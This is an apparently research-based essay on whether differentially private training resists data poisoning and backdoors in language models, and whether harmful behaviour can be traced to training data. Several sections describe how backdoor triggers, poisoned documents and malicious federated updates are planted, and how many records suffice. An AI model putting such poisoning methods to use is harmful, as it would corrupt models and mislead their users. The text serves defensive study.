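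DP-SGD might therefore weaken fixed refusals more than natural replies. With a cap of 1, clipping would shrink a gradient of length 58.56 by a factor of 59 and one of length 7.34 by a factor of 7. This is an inference, because Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues did not use DP. They also measured only the last layer's gradient, averaged over a batch of four prompts. The gradients for different natural replies may partly cancel out in that average. If they were all at right angles, each would be about twice as long as the average, and the contrast with fixed refusals would be about half as large.

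Noise could have the opposite effect. Fixed refusals all use the same words, so a thousand of them should push the model in much the same direction and easily outweigh the noise. Natural replies differ from prompt to prompt, so fewer examples support each thing the model could learn from them. Private training might then produce a model that has learned the stock phrase but not the reasons for using it. Experiments with DP would be needed to show which effect is stronger.

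The answer matters because fixed refusals were less durable than natural replies even in a model trained without privacy guarantees. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned it on another 10,000 harmless ones. After the first stage, the model gave harmful answers to 42 percent of test requests if it had learned fixed refusals and to 35 percent if it had learned natural replies. After the second stage, these rates rose to 80 and 61 percent.

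## Does the guarantee also stop rare harmful data from taking hold?

DP-SGD handles every training example the same way, so a private model that fails to learn three warnings about a heart medicine should also fail to learn three harmful documents. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

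A corrective record can have the same structure as a poisoned one. A backdoor trains the model to abandon its usual answer when a trigger appears, and the warning about the cold remedy does the same, with the name of the heart medicine as the trigger. DP-SGD works only with gradients, which don't indicate whether a change would help or harm users.

### How many records an attacker must change

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to work out how many records an attacker must change. They assign each possible model a cost, which is zero if the model does exactly what the attacker wants and grows as the model departs from it. Let J(D) be the average cost when a developer trains on the clean data D, and let D̃ be the data after the attacker has changed, added or deleted k records. Under pure DP,

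J(D̃) ≥ exp(−kε) · J(D).

To divide the average cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least

k ≥ ln(τ) / ε

records. The cost can be any quantity that is never negative, such as the distance between the trained model and one that the attacker has in mind. A matching bound applies if the attacker counts successes instead of costs.

Suppose an attacker wants the chatbot to recommend the dangerous remedy 90 percent of the time after a certain phrase, up from 0.1 percent without poisoning. At ε = 2, the attacker needs at least 4 poisoned records.

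The bound holds against any attack, including those not yet invented. It holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the training data, as long as they don't know the random noise the algorithm draws. But the minimum is very low at the usual values of ε, and a δ above zero can lower it further.

Ma and colleagues tested attacks on two simple private methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks worked once they changed enough records, but they achieved less than the theoretical bound allows. Private training therefore seemed to be a stronger defence than the bound implies, and Ma and colleagues left the reason as an open question.

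The bound also means that a successful attack can disprove a privacy claim. If changing one record raises the probability of some behaviour from 1 to 50 percent, ε must be at least 3.9 under pure DP. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used poisoning attacks in this way in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice.

### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

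Researchers have tested DP against poisoned text since at least 2021, when Xu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* as a defence that is not tied to one kind of attack. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller tested DP against poisoning on a larger language model in *AMULET* (2025, revised September 2026), which presents a software library for checking how a defence against one risk affects others.

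Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to classify sentences as positive or negative, using 67,349 training sentences. They added a meaningless trigger to some of these sentences and gave them the label an attacker would want. The attack succeeds if the model gives that label to a test sentence containing the trigger. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned records | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy on clean sentences, ε = 8 | Accuracy on clean sentences, ε = 1 |
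|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 94.1 | 89.5 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 93.8 | 88.1 |

With 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor that an ordinarily trained model learned nearly perfectly. With 673 records it roughly halved the attack's success, and with 3,367 it made almost no difference. Compared with the 95.8 percent accuracy of an ordinary model trained on clean data, accuracy under DP-SGD was up to 2.0 percentage points lower at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points lower at ε = 1.

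Waheed and colleagues relate this pattern to the bound of Ma and colleagues, and protection does fade as the number of poisoned records grows. But the bound is far too weak to explain the result with 67 records. At ε = 1, it would allow fewer than ten records to raise the attack's success rate from 2 to 99 percent, and at ε = 8, one record would be enough. As in the experiments with repeated facts and email addresses, the training algorithm protected against many more records than it guaranteed.

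The stronger guarantee also added little protection. With 673 poisoned records, the difference between ε = 8 and ε = 1 was about as large as the uncertainty in each average. With 67 records, the share of sentences with a trigger that received the attacker's label was 3.6 percent at ε = 8 and 2.0 percent at ε = 1, but this difference may not reflect better resistance either. At ε = 1 the model also misclassified about 10 percent of clean sentences. It probably chose the other label by mistake more often than the attacker's, which would make any attack of this kind look less successful.

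The result with 67 records is discouraging for a company that wants to correct its chatbot. All 67 contained the same simple pattern, and the private model hardly learned it. Real corrections could work better, because a pretrained model may already have learned something about drug interactions, whereas nothing in its earlier training connects a meaningless string with a label.

Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context. It removed every trigger and kept the attack's success rate between about 7 and 8 percent at all poisoning levels, but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It worked far better than DP-SGD against 3,367 poisoned records. However, ONION needs readable training text and, unlike DP-SGD, depends on the trigger looking out of place.

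### Is it privacy or clipping that protects the model?

If DP-SGD resists more poison than its guarantee requires, the reason may be how it changes gradients. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisoned examples tended to have longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients tended to point in other directions. They call any defence that reduces these differences "gradient shaping". DP-SGD does this by clipping gradients and adding noise, so they tested it as a defence, whether or not the settings gave any meaningful privacy.

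In one set of tests, the attacker added a single inconspicuous record during retraining to make the model misclassify one chosen case. This worked 47 percent of the time against a simple classifier of shopping records. Clipping without noise cut the rate to 9 percent, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. Without noise, ε is not finite, so the DP guarantee cannot explain the improvement.

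Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could add several records, because capped gradients that point the same way still add up. At every cap, at least 94 percent of the attacks succeeded, although the average number of records needed rose from about one to about five. Adding noise cut the success rate to 7 percent and raised the average number of records needed to 27.5, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy. DP-SGD also failed against a strong attack meant to lower overall accuracy, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic because the poisoned records equalled 40 percent of the clean data.

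Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, answer that DP itself is not a defence. They tested a private method that uses noise in the training objective instead of clipping. The model had to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the attacker replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of one test image. Their measure of vulnerability is

V = (private model, poisoned data − ordinary model, clean data) / (ordinary model, poisoned data − ordinary model, clean data),

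where each term is the model's loss on the image under attack. A perfect defence scores 0, and no defence scores 1. The private models had a median score of about 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5, so they did worse than no defence, and stricter privacy made them worse still.

These scores do not mean that the attacker had more influence over the private models. The numerator includes the harm that privacy does without any poisoning, and the denominator is small because five records barely affected the ordinary model. Ma and colleagues' bound compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski compare the poisoned private model with an ordinary model, which is the alternative a developer would consider. Their comparison also counts harm from noise, which matters because bad advice is just as harmful to someone taking the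 heart medicine whether noise or an attacker caused it. The two results can both be true because they use different baselines.

Oprea and Jagielski also found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning were the ones that privately trained models most often got wrong. On the digits, the correlation between the attack's damage (on a logarithmic scale) and the private models' accuracy was −0.83. Rare cases are likely to have both problems, because few other examples support the right answer.

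Oprea and Jagielski then trained models with clipping but no noise. At three different caps, these models resisted the attack better than ordinary ones in 45, 60 and 50 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that clipping probably explains the earlier successes of DP-SGD, though it helped only about half the time.

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) provides stronger evidence for clipping. In an ordinary network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, 600 of them poisoned, the backdoor worked 97 percent of the time. Clipping alone reduced this to 0.35 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.9 to 97.8 percent. Adding small amounts of noise made no further difference. Clipping was just as effective when 3,000 images, or 5 percent of the data, were poisoned, whereas DP-SGD failed completely at that share in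 the Llama experiment. One likely reason is that the digit network had to learn a harder rule, which was to label each image containing the trigger as the next digit instead of giving them all the same label. The number of poisoned records that private training can resist in one task is therefore a poor guide to the number it can resist in another.

In experiments on backdoors in image classifiers, Razmi and colleagues found that more noise generally lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. The clipping cap, the learning rate and the choice of optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) all changed the size of the effect, and they think these choices explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one setting with heavy noise, a low learning rate and a small cap, the attack worked better than the general pattern would suggest. They speculate that the model learned the trigger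 because it looked the same in every poisoned image, but learned little from the ordinary images.

With well-chosen settings, the loss of accuracy was modest. When Razmi and colleagues poisoned a tenth of one class in CIFAR-10, or about 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1 percent. Accuracy was 88.7 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for the ordinary model. A method that protects only the labels reached 89.5 percent. It adds noise to the labels, which suits this attack because the attack works by attaching wrong labels to images with the trigger.

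Their best defence gave no privacy guarantee. It was PATE, the method in which separate models vote on labels, without the noise and with an added rule that discards any image on which too few models agree. Each model was trained on only a small part of the poisoned data, so the attacker's label rarely got enough votes.

Clipping, noise and splitting the data can each protect a model from poisoning without achieving any particular ε. A developer therefore can't tell from ε alone how well a model will resist poisoning, and has to test this with the specific model, data and settings.

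### What could 250 documents do?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what were then the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

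With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but 100 were not enough. The largest model learned it from 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, even though it saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Anthropic notes that the pretraining result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

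None of these models had a privacy guarantee. The number of poisoned examples should also matter more than their share of the dataset in private training, because the earlier formula for k similar examples doesn't depend on dataset size when ε and δ are fixed. Adding clean text would therefore not be enough to dilute the poison.

VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't limit the effect of 250 such documents, because it provides no limit once 13 sequences change together. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span at least two of VaultGemma's sequences, and seven would be enough to change 13. If the documents began at random places within sequences, all 250 would affect roughly 660 sequences.

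DP-SGD might still resist the documents, as it resisted the 67 poisoned records in Llama. By the earlier estimate for VaultGemma, about 48 sequences that teach the same lesson push the model as hard as the noise does in that direction. If one sequence in each document contains the trigger, 250 documents would push about five times as hard as the noise, and the backdoor could survive. But private models in several experiments have learned much less than such estimates predict, so only an experiment with private pretraining could settle the question.

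Needing many more documents might not deter an attacker. In the Llama experiment, the model learned the backdoor from 67 records under ordinary training, but only about half the time from ten times as many under private training. If private pretraining also raised the requirement about tenfold, an attacker would need around 2,500 documents. A program could write these in minutes, and they would be a negligible share of VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens. The limit may hinder honest correction more than a determined attack, because a company with three incident reports can't produce more incidents on demand, although its staff can write further examples.

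A guarantee that covers all of each user's data would make such an attack harder, because the attacker would need many accounts instead of one. Such a guarantee is more practical for a chatbot's user data than for web text, where it is often unclear who wrote what.

### Finding harmful data by its high loss

A private model's failure to learn rare examples can help overseers find poisoned data. An ordinary model fits almost everything in its training set, including the poison, so its loss on poisoned examples is low and they look normal. Du and colleagues propose training a model with DP-SGD and then looking for training examples on which its loss is still high.

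Their theorem compares the loss on an outlier, meaning an example that even the best possible model would fit badly, with the loss on normal data. If the training set contains n normal examples and c outliers, and all losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − γ

average loss on the outlier − average loss on normal data ≥ T − 2 · [ξ + (exp(ε) − 1 + δ) · √(n · ln(2/γ) / 2) + exp(cε) − 1 + c · exp(cε) · δ].

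Here T is the smallest amount by which the best possible model's loss on an outlier exceeds its average loss, and ξ measures how far the private model falls short of the best possible one. Stricter privacy shrinks most of the terms in the bracket, because the outliers affect the model less, but it also increases ξ, because noise makes the model worse overall. The best ε is therefore neither very small nor very large, and it is smaller when there are more outliers.

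The theorem is useful mainly for this qualitative point. With 60,000 examples and γ = 5 percent, the bound can be above zero only if ε is below about 0.0015. That is far stricter than any practical setting, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

In the experiment with poisoned digits, Du and colleagues ranked all the training images by loss. The table shows how well this ranking separated poisoned from clean images. A score of 100 means every poisoned image had a higher loss than every clean one. A random order would score about 0.5, 1 and 5 in the three rows.

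| Poisoned images out of 60,000 | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping with the best amount of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| 600 | 27.0 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| 3,000 | 14.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The ordinary model got worse at detecting the poisoned data as the attack got stronger, because it had learned the backdoor. Clipping solved most of this problem. The noise in these runs was too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

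Noise mattered more in another test. Du and colleagues mixed images of letters into the digits and trained a network to compress and reconstruct the images. When 10 percent of the images were letters, the score was 72 with ordinary training, 78 with clipping alone and 97 with both clipping and heavy noise. When only 0.1 percent were letters, ordinary training already scored 99.9, and the same heavy noise lowered the score to 90.

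The method also improved DeepLog, a system that learns the normal order of events in computer logs and flags unusual ones. In a test with 16,838 abnormal sessions and 553,366 normal ones, the best published version of DeepLog missed 619 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. Training with DP-SGD and moderate noise reduced these to 383 and 762. With less noise, DeepLog missed 123 abnormal sessions but raised 1,040 false alarms. Du and colleagues argue that the extra false alarms are worth it, since an administrator can check a false alarm but may not learn of a missed fault until it causes a disaster.

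A developer could use this method by training a private model only to screen the data, without releasing it. But each pass through the data took up to 80 times as long as in ordinary training. Screening also requires access to the raw data, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the resulting list of suspect records.

An example with high loss is unusual but not necessarily harmful. Du and colleagues note that their method uses the same effect that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in small groups. A search for poisoned examples among handwritten digits might also turn up the correct but uncommon "1"s with serifs. In the company's data, the three accurate reports about the heart medicine could appear on the list with a planted document, and someone would have to read them all to identify the planted one.

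## Can harmful behaviour be traced to the data that caused it?

Ranking records by loss finds unusual ones, whether or not they affected the model. An investigator who starts from the chatbot's advice about the cold remedy wants to know which records made that advice more likely. Data attribution methods are meant to identify these records by scoring each training record's contribution to a chosen output.

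### Four ways to score a record

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. Let z be the dangerous answer, and let the loss on z be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Then

effect of record j = loss on z after training without j − loss on z after training with j.

Suppose the chatbot has a 2 percent chance of giving the dangerous answer, and a 0.5 percent chance after the company retrains it without a certain forum post. The loss on the answer is 3.9 with the post and 5.3 without it, so the post's effect is the difference, 1.4. A positive effect means the post made the answer more likely.

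This method takes at least one training run per record, and usually many more, because two runs on the same data produce different models. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small version of GPT-2, repeating each comparison with 50 random seeds. Because of this variation between runs, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats a record's effect as a change in the distribution of models that training could produce. By definition, DP limits the same kind of change.

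Influence functions, like the one in the hospital study, avoid retraining. They combine the gradients for the record and z, and use the curvature of the loss to predict how far the trained model's parameters would move if the record had slightly less weight in training.

TracIn, a gradient-tracing method, uses saved versions of the model from different points in training. In its simplest form, the score is

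score of record j = Σ ηₜ · (gradient for j at step t) · (gradient for z at step t),

where ηₜ is the learning rate and the sum covers the steps whose batch contained j. The product of the two gradients is positive if learning from j also made z more likely. Take a model with only two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient for the dangerous answer of (2, 1).

| Record | Gradient | Score from one step |
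|---|---|---|
| Forum post that recommends the remedy to heart patients | (3, 0) | 0.6 |
| Page on an unrelated subject | (1, −2) | 0 |
| Warning against the combination | (−2, −1) | −0.5 |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining. If the data contain two copies of the forum post and either is enough to produce the bad advice, removing one copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives both an effect of zero. A record's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to the training set, taken over every possible order of adding the records. The copy added first gets all the credit, and each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half. With 50 copies, each would get a fiftieth. An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data, so researchers estimate the values from a sample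 of subsets.

### What the guarantee does to these scores

The leave-one-out effect is a change in the logarithm of a probability, so under pure DP it can't exceed ε if the probabilities are averaged over many training runs. The forum post's effect of 1.4 is possible at ε = 2 but not at ε = 1. In practice, DP-SGD often reduces a record's influence far below this limit, as it did in the hospital models for the records of patients who had died.

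The limit can also help an investigator. Suppose a model with ε = 0.1 gives the dangerous answer half the time. Without any one record, it would still give that answer at least 45 percent of the time on average, so there is no point in searching for a single record that caused the behaviour. At ε = 2 that minimum drops to 7 percent, and one record could in theory be the main cause.

Attribution conflicts with privacy, and how much this hinders an investigation depends on who will see the attribution scores and how many records contributed to the behaviour.

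### Tracing inside the company

A developer that holds the raw data can score how much each record contributed to a dangerous answer, even if it trained the model with differential privacy, because differential privacy doesn't restrict internal analysis. But after private training, the scores may not identify the records that caused the answer.

Fu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network of about 600,000 parameters. They trained it with clipping and noise, and with clipping alone, keeping the other settings the same. For a random sample of test images, they listed the 100 training images with the highest TracIn scores in each version and measured how much the lists overlapped. They repeated the test with a Shapley method that needs only one training run.

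| ε | Overlap under TracIn | Overlap under the Shapley method |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 52 percent | 39 percent |
| 7 | 46 percent | 41 percent |
| 4 | 47 percent | 41 percent |

Two random lists of 100 from 50,000 images would overlap by only 0.2 percent on average, so the private models preserved much of the ranking. But about half of each TracIn list changed even at ε = 68, which gives almost no privacy, and much stricter settings changed only slightly more. Some of this change may come from ordinary variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues do not report the overlap between two runs without noise, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to privacy.

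They also changed the labels of 10 percent of the training images and tried to find these images by self-influence, which is an image's TracIn score on itself. This worked only slightly less well with the private models than with an ordinary one.

Both results can hold because the two tasks need different information. In self-influence, the two gradients in the formula are the same, so each step adds the squared length of the record's gradient. This gradient is long when the model assigns the label a very low probability. Detecting a cat image labelled "truck" only requires a model that recognises cats in general, and DP-SGD can usually train one from thousands of examples. The top 100 images for one test case depend on small differences between many similar images, so a little noise can change their order.

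Fu and colleagues also trained the models on the correct labels and changed the labels afterwards, so the wrong labels never affected the models. The test shows that an investigator can use a private model to identify a suspicious record, but not that they can trace a wrong answer to the record that caused it.

Even without privacy, self-influence may add nothing to simpler checks. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) compared ways of finding mislabelled examples, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Self-influence and gradient length scored the same, 0.795, because self-influence is the square of gradient length and so ranks examples in the same order. Ranking by loss scored 0.705.

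Clipping may cause a further error when TracIn is applied to private models, because its formula uses each record's full gradient, whereas DP-SGD learns only from the clipped one. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that scores were much less accurate when the formula assumed a different training algorithm from the one that produced the model. They did not test DP-SGD, but a formula that ignores clipping would probably overestimate the influence of records with large gradients, which include many rare ones.

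Rare records may still influence the trained model more than common ones. According to *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), DP-SGD generally gives weaker protection to examples with a higher training loss. The stated ε is the worst case, and the model depends even less on examples with a low loss.

### Publishing scores under a guarantee

Sharing scores outside the company creates a privacy problem, because a high score for a forum post can reveal that the post was in the training data and that few other records resembled it. Yet a regulator or a contributor may have good reasons to ask for scores.

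Requests are easiest to meet when people ask about their own records. The company can calculate a TracIn score from the person's record, the dangerous answer and the versions of the private model saved during training. If it tells only the record's owner, everyone else keeps their guarantee, because the calculation uses no one else's raw data. Fu and colleagues point out that some accounting methods reach a smaller ε by assuming that nobody uses these intermediate versions. A company that traces behaviour this way can't rely on those methods. Influence functions don't work for this purpose, because they calculate the curvature from all the private records.

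Publishing scores for the whole dataset requires enough noise to hide the largest change that any one record could make to them. For influence functions, this change is very large because the calculation divides gradients by the curvature of the loss, which is close to zero where the loss is almost flat. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained on MNIST, most scores were close to zero, but a few were many orders of magnitude larger.

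The developer can cap the scores, but no cap works well. A low cap makes the few highly influential records look like many others, while a high cap preserves the difference but requires more noise. If a typical score is 0.00001 and the largest are around 10, a cap of 10 at ε = 1 requires noise about a million times the typical score. Fu and colleagues found that even with tight caps, the largest possible change exceeded the average score, so noise proportional to that change would hide most of the scores.

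A larger ε would reduce the noise on one score. But every influence score depends on every record through the curvature, so each score the company publishes adds to the total privacy loss. In the simplest bound, 1,000 scores at ε = 0.1 each add up to an ε of 100.

Shapley values have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues estimated them for a small set of handwritten digits, flipped one label and estimated them again. With three standard methods, the largest change in any score was between 4.6 and 4.9 times the average score. The largest change was more than 100 times the average with the crudest method and about equal to the average with the most stable one. The noise would have to cover the worst possible change, which could be larger than the change from flipping this one label.

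One alternative is to relax the guarantee for records that receive credit. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) studies this idea for documents that a chatbot consults when it answers, rather than for training data. An answer is allowed to depend heavily on a document that it names as a source, but the answers that don't name the document must be distributed almost as if it did not exist.

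Cohen and Zhang prove that this is hard to achieve. A language model writes one token at a time, and the whole answer can violate the condition even if every token satisfies it perfectly. Suppose the model always ends up crediting a document when its answer begins with "yes", but only sometimes when it begins with "no". Then every uncredited answer begins with "no", even if the document had no effect on the first word. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to add accurate credits to an existing model without changing its answers grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

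### When many records share responsibility

Harmful behaviour often comes from many training records rather than one. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Differential privacy (DP) limits the effect of each record, but hundreds of records with similar effects can still change the model's behaviour substantially. In such cases, an investigator can look for the kind of data that caused the behaviour.

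In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced harmful behaviour to training data in models trained without differential privacy. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. Ordinary influence functions start from one answer and tend to find training records that share its incidental wording. For example, when a violent answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the top results concerned subjects such as legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence instead starts from a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil".

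To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring records, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers. The ratings for the trait fell substantially in every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of records could produce a model that behaved worse than one trained on all of them.

A much faster method, the vector filter, measures how strongly each record's text activates the same direction in the model before fine-tuning. It scored 1,000 records in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. Kowal and colleagues also applied the filter to a public collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of records that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction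 score, but an "evil" rating of only 0.8. The filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of flawed maths solutions, probably because their text doesn't look evil.

Private fine-tuning would not change the vector filter's scores, because the filter never uses the fine-tuned model. Removing the suspect records and retraining should also remain a useful test if there are enough of those records. Kowal and colleagues did not test either method with DP, but both conclusions follow from how the methods work.

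Scores for groups are also easier to publish than scores for single records. Suppose the company calculates TracIn scores from the saved versions of its private model and caps each score at 1. Adding or removing one forum post changes the total for all forum posts by at most 1, so the noise added for privacy at ε = 1 averages about 1 in size. If 1,000 posts have an average score of 0.1, their total is 100, and the noise changes it by about 1 percent. The same noise would be ten times as large as a single post's score of 0.1. The ε for publishing the total is added to the ε for training.

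Finding the responsible group doesn't always reveal a fault. In the heart-medicine case, the group with the highest total might be thousands of accurate pages that recommend the remedy to the general public. If the problem is that the data contain too few warnings, attribution can't show this directly, because it only scores pages that are in the data.

### How reliable is tracing without privacy?

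Privacy guarantees can reduce an investigator's ability to trace harmful behaviour to its training data only to the extent that tracing would work without them. In models trained without these guarantees, that ability ranges from almost perfect to almost none.

Liu and Yang (2024) report one of the best tracing results in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*. They trained language models on biographies of invented people, asked for details such as a birth date or phone number, and tried to trace each correct answer to the right biography. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the best standard method identified the right biography for 22 percent of these answers. It often selected records that contained a few tokens with very long gradients. When Liu and Yang scaled every token's gradient to the same length, accuracy rose to 96 percent.

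This task was easy because the answers repeated text from the biographies, so a simple text search would also have worked well. In a harder version, the model had to infer a birth date from the festival on which someone was born, or an address from a nearby landmark. Accuracy fell to 50 percent for the same GPT-2 model and to 13 percent for a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Leave-one-out retraining also identified the expected biography for only about 13 percent of the correct answers that Liu and Yang checked, probably because those answers depended on other records too.

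Private training largely prevents leaks of training data, the harmful behaviour that is easiest to trace. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, privately trained models reproduced none of the planted email addresses and phone numbers. Being unable to trace such leaks therefore matters little to the company. It may matter more when a harmful answer draws on several records, but tracing is unreliable in those cases even without private training.

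Influence scores for ordinary fine-tuning records are only moderately accurate. Deng and colleagues compared estimated scores with the actual effect of leaving a record out of one training step, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Llama 3.2 1B, their improved method scored 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the learning rate, and an older method scored 0.16 to 0.33. For GPT-2, the improved method scored 0.73 to 0.84. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the record was left out, so the influence of records from early in training is harder to estimate.

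Individual training examples sometimes have hardly any influence to trace. When Nautiyal fine-tuned a pretrained model with 160 million parameters to classify sentences as positive or negative, no attribution method gave results clearly distinguishable from noise. According to Nautiyal, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining and barely depended on any single fine-tuning example. In such a case, DP has little influence to remove.

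In late 2026, researchers were still checking whether the standard methods for tracing behaviour to training data work on large models. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for language-model pretraining. It notes that earlier evaluations did not explicitly check whether the texts with high influence scores had the property in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. Checking the scores directly by retraining takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) instead uses fictitious facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them.

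Tracing behaviour to training data is even harder for outsiders who cannot inspect the model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models to estimate attribution scores for such a model. This worked only when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, and it always required the full training data.

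People with an interest in an attribution result can also manipulate it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant in federated learning can raise its own score by adding a few synthetic examples of classes missing from its data. The model's accuracy stayed the same, but most honest participants received a smaller share of the credit.

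A high score is therefore weak evidence that a contributor is to blame. The company would do better to retrain several times without the suspect records and see whether the dangerous advice becomes less common. With a private model, it would probably have to remove a whole group of records to see any difference.

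## Can training data be audited while it stays private?

Tracing a harmful answer, or retraining without the suspect records, requires access to the training data. DP-SGD alone does not restrict that access. A company that trains on a central dataset can therefore search for every text that names the heart medicine and delete the bad ones before private training begins.

However, even full access to the training data doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe planted preferences that survived all 11 of the data filters and similar defences they tried. They recommend auditing the finished model as well.

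Privacy hinders an audit when rules or technology prevent people from reading the training records. Outside auditors often can't read them, and in federated learning even the developer can't. In their study of attribution with limited access, Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls for providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. A summary might show that a model was trained on health forums, but probably not that one post recommended a dangerous remedy.

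### What the server sees in federated learning

Suppose the company trains its chatbot on conversations that never leave users' phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own conversations and calculates an update, the resulting change to each parameter. Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random masks shared between pairs of phones. The masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

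Here is an example with three phones and one parameter. The numbers wrap around at 1,000, so −795 becomes 205 and 1,102 becomes 102.

| Phone | Change it wants | Masks | Number the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +412, +230 | 647 |
| B | 7 | −412, +655 | 250 |
| C | 90 | −230, −655 | 205 |
| Total | 102 | 0 | 102 |

Phone C wants a far larger change than the others, but the server can't tell this from the number 205.

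The server can't unmask phone C afterwards either. Phones often lose their connection during a round and leave masks that nothing cancels. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues designed, each phone therefore gives the others encrypted pieces of its secrets, and the server can collect enough pieces to rebuild a missing phone's masks. A dishonest server could abuse this by pretending that phone C had dropped out, so each phone also adds a second mask of its own. The other phones will help to remove either phone C's shared masks or its second mask, but never both. This rule also prevents an investigator with good reasons from unmasking phone C.

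Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a single malicious participant could submit an update that made the shared model misbehave on inputs of the attacker's choice, while the model remained accurate on its main task. Secure aggregation made the attack easier, because the server could neither notice the unusual update nor trace it to a participant. The same problem arises when the harmful update comes from an honest user whose phone holds bad medical advice. The company may discover that the model has learned the advice without being able to tell which user it came from.

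Giving up secure aggregation would only partly solve the problem. People's data differ so much that honest updates also look unusual, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues built malicious updates that passed several tests for anomalies. They also tested DP for each participant's whole contribution as a defence. Clipping and noise weakened the attack, but the settings that stopped it made the model much less accurate at its main task.

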